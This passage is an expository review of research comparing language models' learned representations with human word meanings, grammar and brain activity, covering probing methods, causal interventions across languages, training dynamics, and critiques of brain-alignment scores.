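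In 2024 researchers at Anthropic used an autoencoder to find a feature in the company's model Claude that was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When they kept the feature's activity high, the model repeatedly brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. This is stronger evidence than a pattern of activity alone, because it shows that the feature affects what the model does. But people choose the features' names, and a bigger autoencoder may split one feature into several, so the set of features found depends partly on the tool.

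### Comparing model concepts with human ones

A model's representation of word meaning can be useful without closely resembling a person's. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people using a standard task from psychology. The participant is given three objects, say a tiger, a boot and a shoe, and picks the odd one out. The study used 1,854 objects, which form 1.06 billion possible sets of three. The researchers collected about 4.7 million judgments from GPT-3.5, which received descriptions of the objects, and the same number from Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which received pictures. They compared these with 4.7 million human judgments.

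They then looked for a list of numbers for each object that would predict the choices. If x, y and z are the lists for three objects, the probability that a participant groups the first two together is

e^(x·y) ÷ (e^(x·y) + e^(x·z) + e^(y·z)).

Most numbers in each list had to be zero and none could be negative, which makes the dimensions easier to interpret. They kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the 66 that earlier research had found for people:

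| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices that the 66 dimensions predict (chance: 33.3%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest score possible, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects placed in the right category (chance: about 10%) | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |

For the last row, the researchers sorted 1,112 of the objects into 18 categories by their position on the map. Both models did nearly as well as people, though neither had been taught about categories. People and both models also shared many dimensions, including ones for animals, food, technology and transport.

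Only people had separate dimensions for white, red and black, and for shapes such as tubes and spheres. The models had narrower categories that people lacked, such as vegetables, headwear, livestock and frozen treats. Color may have mattered less to GPT-3.5 because it never saw the objects, but the difference remained in Gemini, which was given pictures. Both models are from 2023, and newer ones may be closer to people.

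Ratings of single words show a similar gap. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared model and human representations of about 4,442 words, drawing partly on ratings from 829 people. The models matched people on features that don't involve the senses or movement, but not on those that do. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), a preprint that also covers 4,442 words, reports that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on sensory features and links the gain to its training on images. The gain extended even to touch, perhaps because things that look rough usually feel rough.

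*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports a more optimistic result. When language models inferred concepts from material in the prompt, their representations converged on a shared structure that didn't depend on the particular context and that predicted human judgments well. The paper concludes that text alone is enough to learn critical aspects of human concepts. That is compatible with the gap in Xu and colleagues' results, since much of what people know about a tiger is unrelated to how it feels to touch one.

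The clearest mismatch is in how categories are organized internally. People agree that robins and penguins are both birds, but they consider robins much more typical. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s and extracted their embeddings from more than 40 models. They used k-means, a standard procedure, to sort the embeddings into groups, then scored how well the groups matched the human categories, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The average score was about 0.45 for embeddings taken before the first layer and about 0.55 for the best layer inside each model.

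To measure typicality, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between an item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and checked whether it correlated with people's ratings. For most chatbot-style models the correlation was below 0.15, while BERT, a much smaller model, reached 0.38. Word2vec, an older method, and GloVe, a similar one, did better than most chatbot-style models on typicality and about as well as modern models on categories. Learning roughly human categories therefore doesn't require a large language model or training on a modern scale.

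Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. They score a set of categories by adding its complexity and its distortion. Complexity is the number of bits that an item's category gives about which item is meant, and distortion is the average squared distance of items from the center of their group. Eight animals in two groups of four have a complexity of log₂8 − log₂4 = 1 bit. Putting each animal in its own group raises this to 3 bits but removes all distortion. The groups formed from the models' embeddings always had a lower total than the human categories, so they were more efficient by this measure.

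This part of the study is less convincing. K-means chooses groups to keep items close to the center, which the distortion term rewards. Human categories were never meant to do well on that measure, so they could hardly have scored better. The finding about typicality doesn't have this problem, but it assumes that cosine similarity is a fair measure of typicality in a model.

### Is similarity a distance?

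Psychologists have treated meaning as a kind of space since at least the 1950s, when Charles Osgood had people rate words on scales such as good to bad, strong to weak, and active to passive. A word's ratings are its coordinates in that space. Roger Shepard later proposed a general law for how learners extend what they know about one thing to another. Roughly, if two things are a distance d apart in a person's mental space, the chance that she treats them alike is e^(−d). The law works well for simple qualities such as color. But as Landauer and Dumais point out, it can't predict whether people find cheetahs more similar to zebras or to tigers, because it doesn't explain where the distances between such concepts come from. Distributional learning is one possible explanation for those distances.

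If brains do store meanings this way, a language model might share part of the brain's procedure as well as a function. But in 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky raised serious objections to treating similarity as distance. The distance from A to B is the same as from B to A, yet people tend to say that North Korea is similar to China and not that China is similar to North Korea. Also, if A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be very far from C. But Jamaica is similar to Cuba because both are Caribbean islands, and Cuba was similar to the Soviet Union because both were communist, while Jamaica and the Soviet Union had little in common.

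Tversky proposed comparing lists of features instead:

similarity of A to B = θ × (shared features) − α × (features only A has) − β × (features only B has).

Suppose North Korea and China share three features, and North Korea has one known feature of its own while China has five. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.8 − 1 = 1.2, while that of China to North Korea is 3 − 4 − 0.2 = −1.2. The order matters because α is larger than β, which means people pay more attention to the thing they are describing than to the thing they compare it with.

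These objections count against a fixed map, like Wright's map of tigers and rattlesnakes. They are less of a problem for a transformer, which can do more with its lists of numbers than measure the distance between them. Attention, for instance, uses one set of weights for the word being updated and another for the word that may supply information, so "China" can be highly relevant to "North Korea" without the reverse being true. A transformer can also emphasize Cuba's geography in one sentence and its politics in another.

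Du and colleagues found some evidence that the distances between a model's internal lists of numbers don't fully reflect how well its judgments match people's. They compared two models with human similarity judgments in two ways, by asking the models to pick the odd one out and by calculating cosine distances between their internal lists. For Qwen2-VL, which handles images and text, the correlation with people was 0.70 for the answers and only 0.42 for the distances. For the text model Llama 3.1, the two were about equal, at 0.51 and 0.49. The weak typicality scores that Shani and colleagues found also come from cosine similarity, so they might understate what the models can do. Asking the same models which birds are typical would be a useful check.

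### What the designers supplied

A reader of Wright's newsletter, Nonzero, commented that a transformer represents words as lists of numbers before it has processed any text. It has no other way to represent anything. The reader argued that training only changes the arrangement of the lists, so Wright can't say it produces the system for representing words.

Wright accepts half of this in his book, but adds that nobody told the machine to use the lists to represent meaning. The book's Finite Ape reviewer answers that the result was no surprise, because researchers had spent decades building models meant to derive useful representations of meaning from the statistics of text.

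The reviewer is right about the history, but designers can expect a result without building it in. Here they supplied a list of numbers for each word and a task that would lead training to organize the lists. In an untrained network the lists are random, and the cosine similarity of two random lists of length n is typically about 1/√n from zero. For lists of 4,096 numbers that is less than 0.02, so "shoe" is practically as far from "boot" as from "tree". Shani and colleagues followed OLMo-7B through 57 stages of its training. At the earliest, after about 4 billion tokens, the model's groups of words still had almost nothing to do with human categories. Agreement rose to about 0.45 by step 100,000 of 557,000 and improved slowly after that.

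Four billion tokens are about 3 billion words, roughly a hundred times what even a talkative family says to a child in five years. OLMo had adjusted its weights only a thousand times by then, so it may have needed that much text because it learns slowly, rather than because less text would have contained too little information. Latent semantic analysis needed far less text to do well on synonyms, and it had no more inherited equipment than OLMo. Its success makes it harder to argue, at least for word meanings, that networks need so much text mainly to make up for lacking what evolution gave humans.

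Wright's phrase "a system for representing the meaning of words" could refer to the lists of numbers or to their arrangement. Designers supply the lists and training produces the arrangement, but a child also has to learn much of that arrangement, such as the position of "boot" next to "shoe". A better candidate for inherited equipment would be the general features by which a network arranges all its words, such as whether something is alive or is food. A child might be born ready to make such distinctions, while a network has to learn them. These features would also be useful for words that were not in the network's training data.

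By the standards set out earlier, the comparisons support a shared function in models and people. Models group objects much as people do, though they match people less well on typicality and sensory properties. But most of these studies compare patterns and don't disable part of a network to see what stops working. The comparisons don't establish a shared procedure, and they can't show convergence, because every model in them learned from human text.

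## Grammar found inside trained networks

A network needs more than a map of word meanings to put a sentence together. In "The parent near the cars was late", the verb is "was" because it agrees with "parent", although "cars" is closer. Tests with pairs of sentences show that language models usually get such verbs right. But a network could do this by working out how the sentence is built, or by following a shortcut such as matching the verb to the first noun. To find out which, researchers have to look inside the network.

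### Reading grammar off a network's activity

One tool for this is a probe, a small model that researchers train to read a property off the network's internal activity. To look for parts of speech, they run sentences through the network, save its list of numbers for each word, and train the probe to tell from the list whether the word is a noun, a verb or something else. The network's weights stay fixed. If the probe also labels words correctly in new sentences, the lists must contain information about parts of speech.

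The trouble is that a probe is itself a learner. "Table" is nearly always a noun, so a probe could work out which word a list stands for and memorize the label that goes with it, even if the network had no category of nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 that the real task used. If "table" drew label 17, it kept label 17 in every sentence. A network can't have learned these labels from text, so the probe has to memorize them. A good probe should therefore have high selectivity:

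selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Larger probe, ELMo's first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Simple probe, ELMo's second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Simple probe, layer with random weights | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

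The larger probe was so good at memorizing that its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. It also tended to label "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, although the company's name is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe detected a plural ending and a name separately and combined them itself.

For the last row, they kept ELMo's representations of single words but put a layer with random weights on top. The probe did almost as well on this layer as on ELMo's second layer, so judged by accuracy alone, training added almost nothing to the second layer. Selectivity does show a difference, because individual words are easier to identify in the random layer than in the trained one. A probe that finds the part of speech in the trained layer is therefore probably using something the network learned about the word's role in the sentence.

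*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels are too unlike language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so a probe can do no better than memorize the labels. The control task can detect a probe that memorizes, but not necessarily one that learns some grammar itself. The simplest probe is also not always the best choice, because it may miss part of what a network represents. Larger probes were more accurate at finding which other word each word depends on.

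### Looking for whole sentence structures

Linguists often draw a sentence's structure as a tree that connects each word to the word it depends on. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" comes right before "was", but it was the chef who was out of food. In the tree, "was" is one step from "chef" and four steps from "store", through "chef", "ran" and "to".

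Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a network's lists of numbers contain such trees. Their structural probe measures a squared distance between two words,

d(i, j)² = |B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|²,

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the network's lists for the words, and B is a grid of numbers that turns each list into a new one. Training sets B so that the squared distance between any two words comes as close as possible to the number of steps between them in the tree.

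Squaring the distance lets a tree fit into a space. Suppose B puts "was" at (0, 0, 0, 0) and each step along the path to "store" goes one unit in a new direction. "Chef" is then at (1, 0, 0, 0), "ran" at (1, 1, 0, 0), "to" at (1, 1, 1, 0) and "store" at (1, 1, 1, 1). The squared distance from "was" to "store" is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, which is the number of steps, while the ordinary distance is 2.

To recover a tree, the researchers connected all the words of a sentence by the shortest links, then compared the result with trees drawn by linguists. Connecting each word to the next got 48.9% of the links right. The probe got 59.8% with a random layer on top of ELMo's word representations, 77.0% with ELMo's trained first layer, and 82.5% with the best layer of BERT. The same B had to work for every sentence. Giving it more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gain, although the networks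 represented each word with 768 or 1,024 numbers.

In a small demonstration, BERT received sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe still placed the subject and verb close together, though it made mistakes elsewhere, such as attaching "the" to a verb.

These results were good evidence that training had produced something like sentence structure, since neither network had ever received a tree. But Hewitt and Manning gave trees to the probe, and the blog post acknowledges that a probe tests only whether it can extract grammar from the model's activity, which is a narrower question than whether the model has learned grammar.

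### Changing the activity

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) points out that a property may be easy to decode from a network's activity and still play no part in its output. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers have to alter the information and see whether the output changes.

Researchers can run "The parent near the cars" and "The parents near the cars" through a network, copy part of the activity from the second run into the first, and check whether the predicted verb changes from "was" to "were". If it does, that part of the activity influences the verb. They can also set a feature to zero or hold it at a high value, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

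A network can have many thousands of features, and testing each of them would take a separate run. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects:

effect ≈ slope × (feature's activity in one sentence − its activity in the other).

The slope measures how much the result would rise for a small increase in the feature's activity. Gradient descent uses the same kind of slope to change weights, but here the weights stay fixed.

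### One feature for many languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, asked whether a model has a separate plural feature for each language or one that works for many. They compared Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, with Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. They used a sparse autoencoder to separate the activity in each model's middle layer into features. Then they trained a probe for each combination of language and grammatical concept, such as tense in German, and picked out the 32 features that influenced each probe most.

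The overlap between languages was as high as 50% for some concepts. This is the number of features the languages share divided by the number that appear on any of their lists, so two languages with 32 features each would reach about 50% by sharing 21 of them (21 ÷ 43). Feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Llama had about as much overlap as Aya for most concepts, so a model doesn't seem to need training data evenly balanced across languages to develop shared features.

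When the researchers removed every feature that at least two languages shared, the Llama probes' average accuracy fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the quarter of these features that mattered in the most languages lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop.

This experiment disabled the probes, not the model's own grammar. To test the model itself, Brinkmann and colleagues had it translate simple sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they held a single feature at a multiple of its highest normal value. In many cases this changed a present tense to a past one, or a masculine pronoun to a feminine one, and it rarely disturbed other grammatical properties. For some concepts, changing one feature was often not enough, and the researchers had to adjust the strength for particular concepts and languages. Some of the output was nonsense. Certain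 features also strongly affected a probe but not what the model wrote, which is a good reason not to rely on probes alone.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found a similar arrangement for meaning. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. The same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, along with features specific to the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity for opposites with activity for synonyms, the model gave a synonym. The study is better evidence for shared concepts than for shared grammar, because being an opposite is a relation between meanings.

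### Moving grammar from one language to another

Interpretability research is still mostly about English, as *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) notes, and few studies test whether a feature keeps the same role across languages. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) made this their main question. They avoided sparse autoencoders because other researchers had found that these produce different features each time and even find interpretable-looking ones in untrained networks.

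They looked instead for a single direction in the network's activity that controls a grammatical choice. Let b be the network's list at some point in "The man near the cabinet", and s the list at the same point in "The men near the cabinet". If a is a direction of length 1, the intervention is

new b = b + (s · a − b · a) a.

If each list had only two numbers, b might be (5, 0), s might be (0, 10) and a might be (0.6, 0.8). Then s · a is 8 and b · a is 3, so the new list is (5, 0) + (8 − 3) × (0.6, 0.8) = (8, 4). Its value along a is now 8, the same as the plural sentence's, and nothing has changed at right angles to a. Gradient descent adjusts a until the swap changes the model's prediction from "is" to "are". The researchers could then try a direction they had found with English sentences on Italian ones.

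They did this with 15 languages and four models, which had between about 1 billion and 3.4 billion weights. They tested three kinds of grammatical choice:

- A verb has to agree with its subject, as in "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are".
- A pronoun has to fit the person it refers to, as in "James lied because he" and "Mary lied because she".
- A question word can take the place of an object. After "I know that she saw", the reader expects an object, but "I know what she saw" is already complete.

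Not every language had sentences for every test, since Chinese, for example, doesn't mark number on verbs.

A direction found in one language generally worked in others. In all four models, its effect was stronger than in the controls, where the researchers applied it to an unrelated construction or tried to use it to switch the model between arbitrary continuations, such as "dog" and "run" after "The man beside the car". For two of the constructions, the researchers could also change the words the model had to choose between, and the direction still had an effect. This suggests that the effect did not depend only on the test sentences being translations of one another.

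Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar, for all three constructions and wherever in the sentence the researchers intervened. Belonging to the same language family explained less. Some languages were hubs, meaning that their directions worked well in other languages and that they also responded well to directions from other languages. In mGPT, the only model with public training data, a language's hub score correlated with its similarity to the other languages at 0.59 for verbs, 0.85 for pronouns and 0.75 for question words. The hub score's correlations with the amount of training text were 0.23, 0.72 and 0.20. These figures come from only 7 to 13 languages, so Boguraev and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

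The method can find a direction that turns "is" into "are", which shows that the network represents number in a way that affects its verbs. It doesn't show how the network identifies the noun that the verb should agree with. The pronoun test is also less purely grammatical than the other two, since choosing "she" for Mary requires some knowledge of names and people.

Futrell and Mahowald regard probing and interventions as the best answer to critics who think that language models only track strings of words. But they concede that a model's internal analysis of a sentence can be wrong, and that its representations don't always generalize as people's do. Mahowald also worked on the 2026 study, so the two papers aren't independent. On this evidence, networks have functional counterparts of some pieces of grammar. The case is stronger than it was for word meanings because changing a network's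 internal activity changes its output.

### How grammar develops during training

Examining a finished network doesn't reveal the order in which its abilities appeared. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 copies of GPT-2 from different random weights on 181 megabytes of Wikipedia text. Every 100 training steps, they gave each copy 96 language tests, most of which involved choosing between a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. They counted a skill as acquired when the network reached 90% of its final accuracy on that test.

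All the copies ended up above chance on 64 of the tests, and they learned these skills in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.74 between copies. The learning overlapped, since accuracy on nearly all of the tests began to rise within the first 300 steps, even on those that took longest to learn.

The researchers then compared the networks with 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged one and a half to almost six, whom Friedmann and colleagues had recorded at home. The children produced simple sentences first, then questions with words like "what", and finally relative clauses, as in "The boy that I saw sang". In 46 of 48 cases, the networks learned subject-verb agreement in these three constructions in the same order. Three constructions can be learned in six orders, so chance would produce about eight matches.

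The match is less impressive on closer inspection. All 48 networks had the same design and training text, so they amount to far fewer than 48 independent cases. The children also had to produce a construction in Hebrew, while the networks had to choose an English verb. In many test sentences, a network can get the verb right by matching it to the nearest noun. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", both nouns are singular, so a network that matches "is" to "lady" still gets it right. When Evanson and colleagues looked only at sentences where the two nouns differed in number, the networks barely reached chance on questions and didn't rise above it on relative clauses. A version of GPT-2 trained on over 200 times as much text got more than 75% of such sentences right.

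So the small networks were relying on a shortcut for the hardest construction, and perhaps for questions too. The order of learning may simply reflect that short sentences are more common and less complex than nested ones, in which case almost any learner might learn the short ones first, whatever equipment it had. Evanson and colleagues could not separate the effect of frequency from that of complexity.

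The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra thinks her field should pay much more attention to training. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she compares a finished network to an organism whose structure makes sense only in light of its history. Some image classifiers, for instance, contain units that respond strongly to a single category, such as cats. When researchers prevented these seemingly essential units from forming during training, the network's performance improved. Saphra suggests they may be vestigial, left over from an early stage of training.

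Saphra has a similar worry about interventions on finished models. If switching off a unit makes a model bad at French, the unit may represent something about French, or it may just interact strongly with other parts of the network. Watching the model develop during training gives another clue. In one type of language model that fills in missing words, Saphra and her colleagues saw an internal structure form, and immediately afterwards the model improved rapidly at some difficult points of grammar. She also recommends training many copies of a model from different random weights. If the copies with more of a structure are consistently better at a task, the two are probably connected.

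Brinkmann, Boguraev and their colleagues studied fully trained models. Their experiments show that shared grammatical features influence the models' output, but not when those features formed or whether they helped the models learn later languages faster.

### Knowing a language and being ready to learn one

A feature shared across languages could, like a map of word meanings, correspond to something a person either inherits or learns. If a woman's brain used the same cells for plurals in English, French and German, those cells could have taken on that role while she was learning to talk, and they wouldn't show how quickly she could learn Turkish.

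Llama had also been trained on an enormous amount of text before anyone found a plural feature in it, and the features Brinkmann and colleagues describe are part of what it learned about the languages in that text. A structure that helps a model use French correctly may or may not contribute to the readiness that Wright's argument depends on.

An older study, *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* (2020), comes closer to the question by testing how a trained network generalizes rather than what grammar it has learned. It examined whether BERT, after pretraining, favors generalizations based on sentence structure over ones based on word order. BERT did so in three of four cases: forming questions, interpreting words like "herself", and detecting the tense of an embedded verb. The exception was a rule about words such as "any" and "ever", which usually need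 a negative or a question nearby. Pretraining may therefore have given BERT an inductive bias of the kind nativists attribute to children. But the tests covered points of grammar that already appeared in its pretraining text, so this bias could still be a by-product of what it learned there.

### A universal grammar in the network?

Chomsky's universal grammar is supposed to apply to every language, not depend on particular words, influence which sentences people accept, and exist before a child learns her language. Shared features have something like the first three properties. They work across many languages and with different words, and changing them changes what the model writes. They are the closest thing to a universal grammar that anyone has found in a network.

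The fourth property is missing because the features formed while the network was learning the languages that share them. French and German may share a feature for plurals because the network extracted it from both, or because it formed from English alone and then proved useful for the others. Brinkmann and colleagues concede that the shared concepts in such models probably lean toward the way English treats them.

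Overlap in the training text could also produce sharing without any general principle of grammar. Related languages have many similar words, and the software that cuts text into tokens often splits those words into the same pieces. A network that has learned something about a token in Spanish can then reuse it in Portuguese. Boguraev and colleagues found that languages with similar grammar also tend to share more tokens and more words of common origin, and they had too little data to separate these influences. Twelve of their 15 languages are Indo-European, including all seven they tested on all three constructions.

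Shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, because directions also transferred between languages with different scripts. But a shared feature for number could come from common subject matter, since people who write in different scripts still talk about the same world and often need to distinguish one thing from several. Grammatical gender is harder to explain this way because languages often assign different genders to words for the same thing, which makes feature 22860 one of the more interesting findings. But the feature could represent little more than the fact that a language sorts its nouns into classes.

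The pattern of transfer fits learned features somewhat better than a fixed universal principle. A principle shared by all languages should transfer about equally well between any two, but the directions worked best between similar languages. A nativist could reply that similar languages have similar parameter settings, so the pattern doesn't rule out a universal grammar. But a network that just reused whatever its languages had in common should also produce this pattern.

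Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that a model which learns one language thoroughly develops abstractions that make other languages easier to learn. They cite an experiment in which Schäfer and colleagues trained small models on English and a copy of English with every token replaced by a duplicate. Given a limited amount of text, the models learned both versions better when one made up much more of the text than the other. The two versions had no tokens in common, so shared tokens can't explain the benefit, but they had exactly the same grammar, which no two real languages do. Experiments on languages a network already knows can't establish whether its abstractions would help it with a language it has never encountered.

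## How closely networks match the human brain

Wright's looser claim, that a trained network's mechanisms are often "close enough" to the brain's, is about procedure, which Marr called the algorithmic level. Llama's plural feature alone can't test this claim, because nobody has a similar list of features for the brain. But neuroscientists can compare a model's internal activity with recordings of people's brain activity as they read or listen to the same text.

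### The brain's language network

People process sentences mainly with a group of regions in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left side, called the language network. Neuroscientists find it in each participant with a short test called a localizer, in which the participant reads sentences and lists of made-up words. The regions that respond more strongly to the sentences count as the language network.

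The brain's language areas respond little to music or arithmetic. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) reports that they also stay inactive when people interpret actions or work out what someone else is thinking. Some people with brain damage limited to the language areas lose much of their language but can still do mathematics and reason about other people's beliefs. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes formal competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is using language to reason and act in the world.

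A language model has to get both from the same text. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* points out that models learn some skills that researchers had considered prerequisites for learning language, such as working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. This supports Wright's view, but it doesn't show that a model can use these skills to learn another language.

A study of 45 languages from 12 families found much the same language network in speakers of all of them. This consistency fits the idea of an evolved organ but doesn't prove it, because learning can also give adults a dedicated circuit, as Heyes's example of reading shows.

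### Predicting brain activity from a model

A typical study has four steps:

1. Participants read or hear a text while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity. A functional MRI scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels.
2. The researchers run the same text through a language model and save its lists of numbers.
3. For each voxel, they fit a formula that predicts the activity from the model's numbers: predicted activity = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. The fitting procedure also penalizes large values of w, which makes the formula less likely to fit noise.
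4. They apply the formula to text that they left out of the fitting, and calculate the correlation between predicted and actual activity. A correlation of 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

The formula is a kind of probe, with brain activity in place of grammatical labels.

Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1. Researchers estimate the highest realistic score, the noise ceiling, by checking how well other participants' recordings predict one person's. They then report

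normalized score = correlation ÷ noise ceiling.

If the ceiling is 0.18, a model with a correlation of 0.09 scores 0.5. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, used five sets of recordings. These are their results for SmolLM2-360M, a small model, after 4 trillion tokens of training:

| Recordings | What participants did | Noise ceiling | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
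| Pereira | Read short passages | 0.086 and 0.144 (two experiments) | 1.05 |
| Fedorenko | Read sentences word by word | 0.222 | 0.82 |
| Tuckute | Read six-word sentences | 0.559 | 0.63 |
| Blank | Listened to stories | 0.178 | 0.13 |
| Narratives | Listened to stories | 0.181 | 0.05 |

The average is 0.54, but the model predicted brain responses well only for reading, and hardly at all when people listened to stories. A score above 1 doesn't mean that the model is more brainlike than a brain, because the ceiling is an estimate from only nine people in one experiment and six in the other. Dividing a weak correlation by a low ceiling can also make it look impressive.

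This kind of study became prominent in 2021, when Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with the Pereira, Fedorenko and Blank recordings. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, matched them best and reached 100% of the ceiling for one set. The result seemed to suggest that the brain, like the model, is built to predict the next word.

### How the match develops during training

AlKhamissi and colleagues followed eight Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights. The developers had saved copies of each model throughout its training on 300 billion tokens, and the researchers tested 34 of these copies. To keep bigger models from having an advantage, they used only 128 units from each model, chosen with a localizer like the one used for people.

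Until they had trained on about 128 million tokens, the models matched the brain's language network no better than they had with random weights. The match then improved sharply, peaked between 2 and 8 billion tokens, and leveled off or declined. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The match with an early visual area barely changed during training, so the improvement was not general across the brain.

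The first 128 million tokens are about 96 million words, more than a five-year-old has heard by any estimate given earlier. But the delay may only reflect slow learning, as it may with OLMo's word meanings.

The researchers then compared the models' test scores with how closely the models matched the brain. Grammar scores leveled off after about 4 billion tokens, at roughly the same stage as the match with the brain did, while scores on general knowledge and on social and physical reasoning kept rising. Grammar scores also predicted the match significantly better than the other scores did. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the brain's language network deals mainly with formal competence.

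That conclusion agrees with the evidence from brain damage, but the training curves support it only weakly, because anything else a network learns early would follow the match just as closely. The match also began to improve before the grammar scores did, which is odd if grammar drives it. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that pass-or-fail tests hide gradual progress. They couldn't check whether reasoning scores follow activity in other brain regions, because the sentences in existing recordings don't reliably engage those regions.

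As models got better at predicting the next word during training, they also matched the brain's language network more closely, but only for about the first 2 billion tokens. After that, their predictions kept improving but the match did not. If the language network were built for next-word prediction, the match should have kept improving too.

Reading times from 180 people who read stories one word at a time showed a similar pattern. People slow down at words they don't expect. Early in training, the models' prediction errors matched these slowdowns well, but the match weakened as the models became better than people at predicting text. One possible reason is that a model trained on far more text than any person has read is better at predicting rare names and facts. In the larger models, the match with reading times and the match with the brain even began to move in opposite directions. AlKhamissi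 and colleagues think that models that predict text better than people do rely on different mechanisms from people's. If so, pretraining may make a network process language more like the brain for a while and then less like it.

### Finding language units and removing them

A localizer can also show whether part of a model specializes in language. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave 18 language models sentences and lists of made-up words, then picked out the units that responded most selectively to the sentences. Switching off these units severely damaged the models' performance on language tests, but switching off randomly chosen units did not. The selected units also matched recordings from the human language network better than random units did. Some models also had specialized units for reasoning or social understanding, but this varied widely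 between models.

Showing that a network has a functional counterpart requires this kind of evidence, but it isn't equivalent to the evidence from people who lose language and can still do arithmetic. Language models receive nearly all their tasks as text, so damage to the units that process text could make them worse at arithmetic only because they can't process the question.

### What the predictions depend on

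Schrimpf and colleagues found that even networks with random weights predicted brain activity well above chance. In the Pythia study, untrained models scored about half as high as trained ones. If that half reflected a real resemblance to the brain, it would come from the transformer's design, and training would account for less of the match.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found a simpler explanation for how an untrained GPT-2 XL could predict the brain recordings that Schrimpf's group had used. In the Pereira experiments, participants read passages of three or four sentences, with one scan after each sentence. The untrained model carries information about a sentence's length and its place in the passage. It gives each position its own list of numbers, and the sum of these lists over a sentence's tokens grows with the sentence's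 length. These two variables accounted for 98.4% of what the untrained model predicted in one experiment and 100% in the other.

To calculate such percentages, the researchers compared how much of the variation in brain activity, R², different formulas explained:

share accounted for = 1 − (R² of simple variables and model together − R² of simple variables) ÷ R² of model.

If adding the model to the simple variables doesn't improve the prediction, the share is 100%. For the trained GPT-2 XL, the researchers added variables one at a time:

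| Variables | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus word meanings, ignoring context | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus the different senses of ambiguous words | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus grammatical structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Word meanings thus contributed far more than grammar. GloVe, the older method that also did well on typicality, worked about as well as a transformer's embeddings for this purpose. These contributions are all shares of a small total, because GPT-2 XL on its own explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in people's brain activity.

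Feghhi and colleagues also found a flaw in how earlier studies had tested their formulas. Activity in an MRI scan changes slowly, so consecutive scans look alike. If researchers choose the test sentences at random, most will have neighbors in the fitting data, and a formula can do well just by copying those neighbors. With this random split, a model that represented only which scans were close together in time beat GPT-2 XL on the Pereira recordings. When the researchers kept whole passages or stories together, GPT-2 XL did no better than chance on the Blank recordings. The flaw also affects a 2024 study by Hosseini and colleagues, which had reported a good match after about as much training text as a child might hear.

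Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, extended the criticism to many more models. On the same recordings, simple variables for position and word rate did about as well as trained models and fully accounted for the performance of untrained ones.

### How far the criticism reaches

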